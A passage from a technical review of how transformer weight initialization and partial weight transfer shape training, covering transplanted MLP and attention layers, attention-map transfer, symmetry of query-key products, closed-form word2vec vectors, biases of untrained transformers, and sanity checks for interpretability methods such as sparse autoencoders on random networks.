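Shinnick and colleagues also credit the MLPs with useful structure for reversed addition, where transplanted MLPs usually beat transplanted attention layers. But across the nine rules that *Procedural Pretraining* lists for this task, transplanted MLPs never beat a random start. Combining parts of two networks provides better evidence. A network with random MLPs and attention layers from a network trained to remove duplicates reached 54% accuracy on reversed addition. Replacing the random MLPs with ones trained on Rule 110 raised this to 83%,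 and the combined network also scored 94% on lookup, 80% on addition and 99% on sorting. These MLPs had never trained with those attention layers, so some of what they had learned must be fairly general. But given the variation between seeds, 83% is not clearly better than the 76% from a random start.

The evidence from larger models and real data conflicts. *Procedural Pretraining* found that transferring only the attention layers worked best for Java code without comments, while transferring only the MLPs worked best for Wikipedia and web text. A model given only the pretrained MLPs needed 42% of the usual web text to match the loss of a model without procedural pretraining, while a model given all the pretrained weights needed 55%. Transferring all the weights worked best for commented code and mathematics problems written in words.

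In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee and colleagues found the reverse for web text. After training on automata, resetting the attention layers to random values did the most harm on both web text and code, and keeping the MLP and normalization weights hurt performance on web text. The testing method probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since resetting the attention layers amounts to transplanting the MLPs. The two studies also used different synthetic data, architectures and text, any of which could explain it.

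Lee and colleagues suggest that attention learns general ways to track dependencies, whereas MLPs store statistics of the data they have seen and help only if the new data are similar. Results from vision fit this account. Qin and colleagues initialized image classifiers with either the attention layers or the MLPs from each of three pretrained vision transformers. The MLPs improved results by 11.7, 3.9 and 4.4 points. The attention layers improved them by 5.7 points in the first case but worsened them by 1.6 and 0.9 points in the other two. The pretrained models had also learned from photographs, so their MLPs probably held features that the new classifiers could use directly.

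Attention might transfer more broadly than MLP layers partly because of its query-key product. If this product is close to the identity, two copies of a token score highly together whatever vector represents that token, even when a new vocabulary brings new embeddings. An MLP unit that responds to the direction $(1,0)$ is useful only if the new network puts something relevant in that direction. This difference would explain why attention layers trained on copying help so much with lookup, which requires finding an earlier copy of the same marker. The explanation is a conjecture because none of these studies inspected the query-key products of the transplanted layers.

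Lee and colleagues looked for induction heads by feeding the models random sequences that repeated and comparing each head's attention to the matching position with its attention in sequences that did not repeat. They counted a head as an induction head if its score exceeded the 99th percentile among heads in randomly initialized models. About 1% of random heads count by definition, so the 22-fold increase after training on automata means that roughly one head in five did. Transplanting attention layers would carry these heads over, whereas transferring only first-order statistics would not.

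### Copying a subset of a larger network

A transplant can also take part of every matrix instead of whole layers. In *Initializing Models with Larger Ones* (2023), Xu, Chen and colleagues use a method they call weight selection, which initializes a small network with a subset of the weights of a larger pretrained one in the same family. The method uses the larger network's first layers and takes evenly spaced rows and columns from each matrix, so that each layer's output channels still match the next layer's input channels. Small image classifiers initialized this way trained faster and became more accurate.

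Weight selection's gain over random weights may come from statistics it preserves rather than from the exact values. An evenly spaced sample of a layer's units has roughly the same covariance as the full layer, and corresponding parts of the query and key matrices remain correlated. Covariance transfer and mimetic initialization are more informative comparisons than random weights because they supply some of these statistics without the values. Any advantage of weight selection over them must come from the values themselves or from patterns that the two schemes leave out.

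### How far later training moves the weights

If pretrained weights are a good starting point, later training may not need to change them much. Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, trained GPT-2-type models on various kinds of non-linguistic data and then on English, Dutch and Chinese text. They measured how far each attention matrix moved during the language stage:

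$$\delta=\frac{\|W_{\text{after}}-W_{\text{before}}\|_F}{\|W_{\text{before}}\|_F}.$$

For instance, if a matrix has a norm of 10 and training adds a change with a norm of 4, the shift is 0.4. They averaged this shift over the query, key, value and output matrices.

Models first trained on piano music, artificial grammars or cellular automata with 16 states had average shifts of about 0.34, less than models that started from random weights. They also learned the text faster, and the best needed only about 60% as many training tokens. Across the kinds of data, the size of the shift had a correlation of 0.96 with the change in loss, and smaller shifts accompanied larger improvements. A first stage on English Wikipedia produced the smallest shift and by far the largest improvement.

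Training on automata with 256 states was an exception. It moved the weights a long way in the first stage, but the language stage then moved them as far as it moved random weights, and the early advantage in loss eventually vanished. Training can therefore build a lot of structure that is useless for language.

The correlation does not show that being close to the final weights causes faster learning. A model that already predicts text well receives smaller corrections, so a good start could by itself produce small shifts. The measure also depends on scale. A change with a norm of 4 counts as 0.4 in a matrix of norm 10 but as 0.2 in one of norm 20, so a first stage that only enlarged the weights would make later shifts look smaller. The results for 256-state automata suggest that scale is not the whole explanation, since their first stage changed the weights strongly without reducing the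 later shift. Protein sequences and random numbers lowered the loss slightly but did not reduce the shift either.

The lower loss also brought little improvement on grammar and comprehension tests. Wikipedia raised the average score by a little over one percentage point. No other kind of data changed it by a clear margin, and the largest estimated gain among them, from the 16-state automata, was under one point. The Wikipedia result contrasts with that of Lee and colleagues, who found no benefit from a first phase of training on ordinary text. But they then trained their models on billions of tokens of text, while Veitsman and colleagues used a small corpus, where extra language data should help more.

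### Attention maps without the weights

Attention transfer gives a student network the pretrained teacher's attention maps for each image, but none of its weights. In the copying version, Li and colleagues ran the teacher on every image, during training and afterwards, and used its maps in place of the student's own. In the imitation version, the student computed its own maps, and an extra loss term trained them to match the teacher's. Both versions give the student new information with every image, so neither is strictly an initialization.

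Imitating the maps recovered the full benefit of fine-tuning on ImageNet, while copying them recovered 78%. Maps from an untrained teacher lowered accuracy from 83.0% to 72.7% when copied and to 76.3% when imitated, so the student needs the maps' learned content, not just a fixed pattern.

Copying the attention maps from only the last 15 of the 24 layers worked nearly as well as copying them all, and copying the last layers helped more than copying the first. Copying 12 of the 16 heads in each layer also worked nearly as well as copying all of them. Copying only the teacher's queries, and letting the student learn its own keys, gave 85.6%, slightly more than copying the complete maps (85.1%). Li and colleagues think the student benefits from some freedom to adapt its attention to the new task.

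The recovered share fell when the teacher had learned from different images. The table gives percent accuracy for large vision transformers with copied maps. COCO contains images of everyday scenes, and iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals.

| Teacher trained on | Student tested on | From scratch | Fine-tuned | Copied maps | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.1 | 78% |
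| ImageNet-22K | ImageNet | 83.0 | 85.5 | 84.4 | 56% |
| COCO | ImageNet | 83.0 | 85.2 | 83.1 | 5% |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist 2017 | 49.7 | 75.9 | 69.1 | 74% |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 | 64.3 | 79.9 | 71.8 | 48% |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist 2019 | 66.2 | 83.8 | 77.9 | 66% |

With COCO, fine-tuning still added more than two points, but the maps added almost nothing. The pretrained weights must therefore have contained something useful that the maps lacked. However, a mismatch between datasets does not always make the maps so much less useful. Maps from FLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of captioned web images, recovered 82% of its benefit on ImageNet.

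The student with imitated maps matched the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, where both reached 85.7%, but the fine-tuned model had learned features that held up better elsewhere. On four other test sets, with harder photographs, artistic renditions, sketches and newly collected images, the student had only 64% to 91% of the fine-tuned model's advantage over training from scratch.

### The same maps in a different architecture

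In Qin and colleagues' experiments, maps from DeiT, DINO, MoCo-v3, MAE, iBOT, SigLIP 2 and SAM helped the student, while maps from DINOv2, a version of DINOv2 with extra "register" tokens, CLIP and BEiTv2 harmed it. Li and colleagues had not tested any of the four families that did harm. Changes in accuracy ranged from a gain of 13.9 points with the smallest DeiT to a loss of 5.1 points with a DINOv2 model with registers.

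Both extremes came from the copying version, in runs of 20 epochs. A small student trained from scratch reached 63.1% in that time, which leaves more room for gains than in Li and colleagues' fully trained models. With imitation, the losses were smaller, at 1.5 and 0.9 points for the two small DINOv2 models. They persisted in runs of 100 epochs and on the iNaturalist datasets, so the short schedule does not explain them.

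It is also not entirely clear what Qin and colleagues copied. They describe the method as copying the teacher's attention weights and freezing them, but a student with its own features would then compute different attention maps from the teacher's. Elsewhere they treat the copied maps as identical to the teacher's, as they were in Li and colleagues' version. The imitation experiments avoid this problem and divide the families in the same way.

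Qin and colleagues trace the failures to parts of the teachers that the standard student lacks, because adding those parts to the student made the maps helpful in all four families. The DINOv2 models use LayerScale, CLIP has an extra normalization step, and BEiTv2 has both LayerScale and learned scores for relative positions. Without any maps, adding the same parts lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 3.0 points.

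During imitation, a standard student's maps matched the teacher's almost perfectly in the early layers but diverged sharply in the last three. The maps of a student with the teacher's parts stayed close to the teacher's throughout. Late layers were the most useful in Li and colleagues' experiments, so a failure there should be especially harmful.

The other explanations that Qin and colleagues tested did not fit. Changing the imitation loss function did not change which families failed, and giving that loss more weight made the failures worse. The teachers' training methods do not separate the groups either. DINO and DINOv2 both learn by predicting their own outputs for altered versions of an image, and SigLIP 2 and CLIP both learn to match images with captions, but only DINO and SigLIP 2 helped a standard student.

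Poor attention maps do not explain why some teachers failed. The team measured how well each model's last attention layer located the main object in a photograph. DINO scored 79.9%, DINOv2 69.8%, CLIP 68.9% and DeiT 51.6%. DeiT's maps were the worst at finding objects but among the most helpful to the student. A map's value to another network therefore depends much less on how well it picks out objects than on whether that network can reproduce and use it.

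## Predicting what training will produce

Damaging or transplanting pretrained weights can show what mattered, but only after training is done. A harder test is to predict the result of training from the objective, the data or the starting weights. The prediction can be about the statistics of the trained weights, how quickly and how well the network learns, or what it does with particular inputs. Success with one does not guarantee success with another. For example, Garbers and Oh found that the size of GPT-2's matrices changes predictably with depth, but models initialized with this trend learned no better.

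### Why the objective affects symmetry

Saponati and colleagues predict weight statistics from the objective, starting from the multiples of $x_i^Tx_j$ that training adds to the query-key product $W$. Each addition raises or lowers the attention score $x_iWx_j^T$. The multiple $\beta_{ij}$ is positive if reading from token $j$ would reduce the error on token $i$, and negative if it would increase the error. Over a whole text, a training step therefore changes the product by

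$$\Delta W\propto\sum_i\sum_{j\in C_i}\beta_{ij}\,x_i^Tx_j,$$

where $C_i$ is the set of tokens the model may use to predict token $i$. This set includes later tokens in BERT-style training but not in GPT-style training.

The derivation leaves out the softmax and treats $W$ as if the optimizer changed it directly. The optimizer actually changes $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which multiplies each term by $W_QW_Q^T$ on one side or $W_KW_K^T$ on the other. These factors are on average multiples of the identity when $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are independent random matrices, but training can change that.

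Suppose $x_1=(1,0)$, $x_2=(0,1)$, and both directions contribute, with multipliers $\beta_{12}=3$ and $\beta_{21}=2$. The update is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\2&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which is nearly symmetric. To measure this, Saponati and colleagues split a matrix $M$ into a symmetric part $M_s=\tfrac12(M+M^T)$ and an antisymmetric part $M_a=\tfrac12(M-M^T)$, and compare their sizes:

$$s=\frac{\|M_s\|_F^2-\|M_a\|_F^2}{\|M\|_F^2}.$$

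The printed formula has an extra factor of 2, which contradicts the stated range of −1 to 1. A symmetric matrix scores 1, an antisymmetric one −1 and a large random one about 0. The update above scores $12/13\approx0.92$. The 3 in that update comes from using the later token 2 to predict token 1. GPT-style training would leave it out, and the score would be 0. GPT-style training should therefore leave the score near its starting value, while BERT-style training should raise it.

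The prediction depends on the two multipliers being similar, which Saponati and colleagues assume but do not derive. BERT also hides only about 15% of the tokens at a time, and both directions contribute in the same step only if both tokens of a pair are hidden. By their count, updates in which both contribute are only about 18% as numerous as the others.

### Why some columns might dominate

The same formula suggests how a few columns of $W$ could become much larger than the rest. Suppose the token $(2,0,0)$ helps predict three others, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, each with a multiplier of 1. The updates add up to

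$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0\\2&0&0\\2&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Training enlarges particular columns when a token helps predict many others, and particular rows when many others help predict it. In next-token training, the first token of a text only helps predict others, and the last token is only predicted.

Saponati and colleagues define a directionality score

$$d=\frac{r-c}{r+c},$$

where $c$ is the total length of the columns that exceed the average column length by more than a chosen number of standard deviations, and $r$ is the same for rows. The example scores −1 if that number is 1, because it has one unusually long column and no unusually long rows.

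The argument for dominant columns is weaker than the one for symmetry. Every pair has one token that helps predict and one that is predicted, so the two roles are equally common overall. The theorem derives dominant columns by assuming that most kinds of token appear more often in the helping role. In its printed proof, row lengths also end up varying more than column lengths, which by its own lemma would make dominant rows more likely. The case for dominant columns therefore rests mainly on measurements.

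### Scores in public models

Saponati and colleagues computed both scores for dozens of pretrained models. The table gives some of the medians across layers.

| Model | Training | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | Hidden tokens | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| BERT-base | Hidden tokens | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-large | Hidden tokens | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| ModernBERT-base | Hidden tokens | 0.18 | −0.04 |
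| GPT-2 | Next token | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 XL | Next token | 0.12 | −0.23 |
| Llama 2 13B | Next token | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Next token | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | Next token | 0.00 | −0.58 |

BERT-style models are usually much more symmetric than GPT-style models, as the theory predicts, although ModernBERT scores about the same as Llama 2 13B. Directionality separates the groups less well. BERT-tiny has more dominant columns than any of the GPT-style models, and Llama 3 8B appears twice in the full table, with scores of −0.65 and 0.01.

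These models also differ in size, data and architecture. For a fairer comparison, Saponati and colleagues trained the same 12-layer architecture with each objective on Wikipedia, web text and online comments. BERT-style training produced more symmetric products on all three, though the difference in directionality was smaller on some of the datasets. This is good evidence that the objective affects symmetry, and the prediction did not depend on details of the text or the task.

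The prediction is still coarse. The identity matrix and its negative both have a symmetry score of 1, so the theory cannot explain why GPT-2's diagonals often have the opposite sign to those of vision transformers.

### Starting with symmetric attention

If training makes attention symmetric, starting with symmetric attention might shorten training. Saponati and colleagues tested this in BERT-style models by initializing $W_K$ with the same random values as $W_Q$. The last column of the table shows how much earlier the symmetrically initialized model reached the ordinary model's final loss, as a share of the full training run.

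| Layers | Training text | Ordinary start, final loss | Symmetric start, final loss | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Online comments | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| 4 | Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| 4 | Web text | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 12 | Online comments | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| 12 | Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12 | Web text | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |

The gains are much smaller in the larger model. On Wikipedia, the symmetric start lowered the loss by 0.172 in the 4-layer model but by only 0.009 in the 12-layer model. Saponati and colleagues say the method still needs testing in large models and other domains.

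It is also unclear whether symmetry itself produced the gains. When $W_K=W_Q$, the query-key product is symmetric, but it also has a large positive diagonal, so each token attends most to tokens like itself. Trockman and Kolter's recipe also produces this diagonal. With their constants for vision, the product would have a symmetry score of about 0.5 before truncation, close to that of BERT-base. Saponati and colleagues regard the recipe as a special case of symmetric initialization, but their own experiment could equally be seen as a version of the recipe. Testing a symmetric product whose diagonal averages zero would help show whether the gains come from symmetry or from the diagonal.

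The models differed in how symmetric they were after training. The products that started out symmetric became less so, but remained more symmetric than those with an ordinary initialization. The objective therefore predicts the direction of the change better than the final value.

### Word vectors from counts

The structure of the data allows more detailed predictions, at least in simple models. Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a vector and trains the vectors so that words that often occur near each other have large inner products. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) showed how to calculate vectors very similar to the trained ones directly from word counts.

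Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur close together. If the words were independent, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The relative deviation from independence is

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

This is 0 when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 when they do so three times that often, and −2 when they never do.

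Karkada and colleagues replaced word2vec's loss with the leading terms of its Taylor series and weighted all pairs of words equally. With the word vectors as the rows of a matrix $W$, training then minimizes

$$\|WW^T-M\|_F^2.$$

The best vectors with $d$ dimensions use the $d$ largest eigenvalues of $M$. Along direction $k$, word $i$'s coordinate is $\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,v_k(i)$, where $\lambda_k$ is the eigenvalue and $v_k$ is its eigenvector. Rotating all the vectors together gives an equally good solution.

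From small random weights, training learns these directions one after another, strongest first. If the weights start with variance $s_k^2$ along direction $k$, learning that direction takes about

$$\tau_k=\frac{1}{\lambda_k}\ln\frac{\lambda_k}{s_k^2}.$$

With eigenvalues of 4 and 1 and a starting variance of 0.0001, the times are 2.6 and 9.2. Reducing the starting variance a hundredfold increases them to 3.8 and 13.8 but does not change the final inner products. In this model, the random starting weights affect only the timing and the rotation, so a better initialization could speed up learning but not improve the end result.

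Karkada and colleagues tested the approximation on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200-dimensional vectors. Vectors calculated directly from $M$ solved 66.3% of a standard set of analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", compared with 68.0% for trained word2vec. An older shortcut, which uses the logarithm of $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$ instead of $M$, solved 8.4%. The logarithm approaches minus infinity for pairs that almost never occur together, so the shortcut uses most of its capacity to fit them. The strongest directions in both the trained vectors and those of the simplified model corresponded to three common Wikipedia topics, biography, government and geography.

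### A circle of seasons

Language models tend to represent the months of the year as points on a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how often two months occur together in text, which depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year.

Four seasons are enough to see how this works. Suppose that $M$ is 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.6 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the matrix is

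$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2&-0.6&0.2\\0.2&1&0.2&-0.6\\-0.6&0.2&1&0.2\\0.2&-0.6&0.2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1.6, 1.6, 0.8 and 0. The eigenvalue 0.8 gives all four seasons the same coordinate, 0.45, so it does not distinguish between them. The two eigenvalues of 1.6 place winter at $(0.89,0)$, spring at $(0,0.89)$, summer at $(-0.89,0)$ and autumn at $(0,-0.89)$, so the seasons lie on a circle in the right order. Using all three coordinates, the inner products match the table. For example, the inner product of winter and summer is $-0.89^2+0.45^2\approx-0.6$.

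For the twelve months, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. The lowest-frequency pair forms the circle, and the higher-frequency ones add smaller ripples. Historical years do not wrap around, so they lie on an open curve. For US states, the strongest directions vary slowly across the map. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of large language models.

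The months form a circle even without data on how often they occur together. Karkada and colleagues erased all co-occurrences between months from a table of 25,000 words, and vectors with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in the right order (leaving out "May"). Other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", contain the same information. The deletion affects only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, too few to change its strongest directions much.

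The theory does not cover everything a full language model does. Word2vec gives each word a single vector, whereas a language model changes its representation of a word to fit the context. "May" can be a month or a verb, and when the prompt made clear that it was a month, the circle of months became more regular from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues do not explain this. Co-occurrence counts also ignore word order, so they cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

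The theory also does not predict the attention and MLP weights that build the circle or use it to answer questions about dates. Its success in large models suggests that simple statistics of text determine part of what these models represent, but the models may have learned this differently from word2vec.

### Preferences before training

Networks with ordinary random weights are already biased toward some outputs before training, although most studies of initialization use these weights as the neutral baseline. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed sequences of random tokens to untrained transformers and recorded which token each one predicted next. The table shows the percentage of sequences for which each model predicted its most frequent token. If the predictions were uniform across the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the most frequent token would typically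 account for about 0.04% of predictions over 10,000 sequences.

| Untrained model | Random seed | Sequences of 64 tokens | Sequences of 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 | 42 | 2.60 | 5.20 |
| Small GPT-2 | 43 | 3.00 | 6.75 |
| GPT-2, 1.2 billion parameters | 42 | 3.95 | 6.35 |
| GPT-2, 1.2 billion parameters | 43 | 5.20 | 10.20 |
| Small Llama 2 | 42 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Small Llama 2 | 43 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

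The favourite depends on the seed. The larger GPT-2 had the same favourite at every sequence length, but the small GPT-2 with seed 42 had a different favourite at each of the three lengths tested. Li and colleagues call the effect robust across architectures, although it is barely visible in Llama 2.

They trace the preference mainly to the nonlinear function in the MLPs. If the function sets negative numbers to zero, even unrelated inputs produce hidden values with a positive average. The next weight matrix turns this shared average into a shared direction. In a simplified network, two independent random inputs have a cosine similarity of 0 before the first MLP and $1/\pi\approx0.32$ after it, and the similarity approaches 1 with more MLPs. Tanh, which treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically, keeps the similarity at 0.

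Attention strengthens the effect because averaging over many tokens cancels their differences but preserves what they share. If attention averages $T$ tokens after one simplified MLP, the similarity between two sequences becomes

$$\frac{T}{T+\pi-1},$$

or 0.98 for 128 tokens. In a more realistic 12-layer network, the average similarity was 0.46 with both kinds of layer, 0.25 with MLPs alone and almost exactly 0 with attention alone. The model then favours whichever token's vector happens to point in the shared direction. This rule correctly identified the favourite in 76% of 100 untrained networks.

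The same mechanism may explain why Llama 2 has such weak preferences. Its MLPs multiply the output of the nonlinear function by a second random projection, which is negative about as often as positive, so most of the shared average should cancel.

### What remains after training

To test whether these preferences last, Li and colleagues trained a network for one pass through OpenWebText. They picked the 50 dimensions of the final hidden layer with the strongest initial bias and measured how closely the trained network's responses to random sequences correlated with those of the untrained one. The correlations were small but consistently higher than those with a network trained from another seed, although the two distributions overlapped.

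Li and colleagues describe this as persistence of the token preference, but they measured hidden dimensions, not predicted tokens. They chose the hidden layer because training acts on it less directly. The experiment therefore does not show that a trained model still favours the token it preferred at the start.

A trained model still carries enough of a trace of its starting weights to identify its seed. Li and colleagues developed a test, SeedPrint, that finds the dimensions in which two models both respond strongly and checks whether their responses correlate more than expected by chance. They trained four small Llama-style models from different seeds on about 10 billion tokens. The test matched each model to its own starting weights, with p-values below 0.01. It found no significant match with the starting weights of other seeds, even though all four models were trained on the same data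 in the same order.

SeedPrint also identified models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B. This is useful for tracing where a model came from, but it provides little evidence about initialization, because the fine-tuned models also inherited Llama 2's trained weights.

### Effects that do not depend on the seed

Some properties of the starting weights have the same effect whatever the seed. With ordinary random weights, attention begins close to a plain average over all the tokens so far. The average of $i$ independent vectors has $1/i$ of their variance, so the output at position 32 has only 18% of the standard deviation of the first token's output. Li and colleagues report that this imbalance helps cause attention sinks, the excessive attention to the first token seen in many trained language models. In this case, architecture and initialization together predict a result of training.

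The scale of the starting weights may also affect what kind of solution a network learns. Zhongwang Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that this scale determined whether a transformer composed rules or memorized, with small weights favouring composition. Hang and colleagues later found that small starting weights lowered the loss of language models. This does not replicate the earlier result, because a lower loss does not show that a model composes rules.

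Tong and colleagues make a similar but more specific prediction for Mamba, using the starting decay to predict whether retrieval or memorization develops first. The decay mostly affects timing, so a network that still memorizes when training ends may only need more training. Researchers who judged Mamba's recall using default starting weights therefore underestimated it.

### From predicted structure to predicted behavior

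The evidence is strongest for predictions of weight statistics. Saponati and colleagues predicted how the training objective affects symmetry, and Karkada and colleagues calculated whole sets of word vectors, which are the only weights in their simplified model. Predictions about learning speed are less reliable. The symmetry argument does not explain why the same starting pattern saves 73% of the training time in one model and none in another.

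The link between structure and ability is clearer in word vectors. A model solves analogies by relying on differences such as "man" minus "woman" and "king" minus "queen" being nearly the same vector. Karkada and colleagues compared the shared part of these differences to the part that varies like random noise. The ratio roughly predicted which categories of analogy the vectors could solve. Adding dimensions to the vectors first captured more of the shared part, then added mostly noise, though accuracy did not always fall as a result.

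Even here, the prediction is about a category of problems, not individual ones. The calculated and trained vectors solve almost the same share of analogies, but two models with equal scores can make different mistakes. Even less can be predicted about a language model's individual answers. The token to which an untrained GPT-2 gives the highest probability can often be predicted from its weights. After training, however, the known trace of the seed is a faint correlation on random sequences, and Li and colleagues' tests do not connect it to how the model answers an ordinary prompt.

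## What a copied pattern means for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes by examining its weights and its activations, the vectors that pass between its layers. Their evidence is often a pattern that looks too orderly to be accidental. Mimetic initialization weakens such evidence because it puts orderly patterns into untrained networks. For example, a strong diagonal in a query-key product may come from training or from an initialization formula with two constants.

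### Copying scores

An attention head copies if attending to a token makes the model more likely to output that same token. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic proposed a way to detect this from the weights alone. The embedding matrix $W_E$ holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the model's final vectors into a score for each possible next token. With the value-projection product in between, they form a table

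$$T=W_E\,W_VW_{proj}\,W_U,$$

whose entry for tokens $i$ and $j$ is the amount by which attending to $i$ raises the score of $j$. A copying head has large positive numbers on the diagonal of $T$. The copying score, as *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits* describes it, is the share of $T$'s eigenvalues that are positive.

This is different from a diagonal in the raw value-projection product, which is what Trockman and Kolter plotted. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, let $W_E$ be the identity, and let $W_U$ swap the two directions. If the value-projection product is the identity, then

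$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Attending to either token promotes the other, and only one of the two eigenvalues, 1 and −1, is positive. If the value-projection product is also a swap, its diagonal is zero, but the two swaps cancel and the head copies perfectly. The diagonal is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for copying.

In some language models the two readings nearly coincide. $T$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $W_VW_{proj}W_UW_E$. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so $W_UW_E$ is $W_E^TW_E$, which is close to a multiple of the identity when the embeddings are random. Before training, the copying score then depends only on the raw product $W_VW_{proj}$. If that product is independent random noise, its eigenvalues scatter evenly around zero and the score is about 50%. Adding a positive diagonal as large as the noise, as in $0.2Z+0.2I$,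 shifts all the eigenvalues to the right, so nearly all have a positive real part. The layer as a whole would then score close to 100% before any training. With the negative diagonal of the vision recipe, it would score close to 0%.

Such a score would not be wrong. The untrained layer really does promote the tokens it attends to. But the score could not show that training had built a copying mechanism, or that the model used one for anything. It can also hide exceptions. The table

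$$\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

has two eigenvalues of 1, yet attending to the second token lowers that token's own score.

The Anthropic researchers had much better evidence for induction heads, the heads that continue a repeated sequence. In a two-layer network, they found that the keys of these heads depended on the output of one first-layer head far more than they would with random matrices of the same shape. The heads also continued repeated strings of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

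### Interpretable features in random networks

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for structure in activations instead of weights. An autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers call the dictionary's entries latents and hope that each one stands for a single concept. To check whether a latent is interpretable, they show a language model some passages where the latent is active, ask for a short description, and test how well the description predicts where else the latent is active.

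Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of public language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training. They also replaced the trained weight matrices with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, in one version including the embeddings and in another leaving them intact. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so even repeats of the same token had different inputs.

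The control scored close to chance, as expected. But in many settings, especially in the larger models, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained one. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had also found, in a study of one-layer language models, that such scores separated trained networks from random ones.

Much of the structure probably comes from the text. Each word is absent from most positions, so a list of which word occurs where is already sparse. Suppose an input vector is $x=Dz$, where only a few entries of $z$ are nonzero. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse $z$. In toy experiments, random MLPs also made some inputs look sparser than before. Heap and colleagues leave open whether this added sparsity or the sparsity already in the text matters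 more in transformers.

The latents did differ in what they responded to. In the random networks, they mostly responded to one token or a few in every layer. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A latent that detects the word "dog" is easy to describe and therefore scores well, but even an untrained network can have one. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score cannot show that sparse autoencoders have found what a trained model learned, though they do not conclude that the autoencoders miss it.

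On some measurements, the networks filled with matched noise were closer to the trained model than Pythia's own starting weights were. Trained networks therefore differ from ordinary untrained ones partly in the scale of their matrices. Researchers who compare a trained network only with ordinary starting weights can mistake this difference in scale for learned structure.

The result also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite chess work by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. In text, many useful concepts correspond to particular rare words, whereas a knight fork in chess is a relation between several pieces that no single input token represents.

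### Random dictionaries for a trained model

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used a trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one version, the dictionary's directions were frozen at random values while the rest of the autoencoder was trained. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The table gives results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, averaged over three seeds. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. Probing measures how accurately a single latent identifies a concept, where guessing should give 0.50. Editing measures whether changing latents changes one fact, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

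| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen, random with the activations' covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen, uniformly random | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders, but some of these results support that better than others. A frozen random dictionary is nearly as good for probing, presumably because almost any concept will correlate with some of its 73,728 latents. It is clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Across all tests of the constrained autoencoders, the trained ones had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

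The dictionary that stays close to its random start does best of the three, but it is also the least random. Its constraint leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any feature at right angles to that start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Even with a minimum similarity of 0.95, a direction can reach 0.31 with a learned feature at right angles to its start, and the editing score fell only to 0.68.

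Comparing the two frozen dictionaries shows that matching the covariance closes 33% of the gap in explained variance between uniformly random and trained directions, but does not improve editing. Explained variance depends mainly on where the activations vary, whereas editing requires a direction to have a specific effect.

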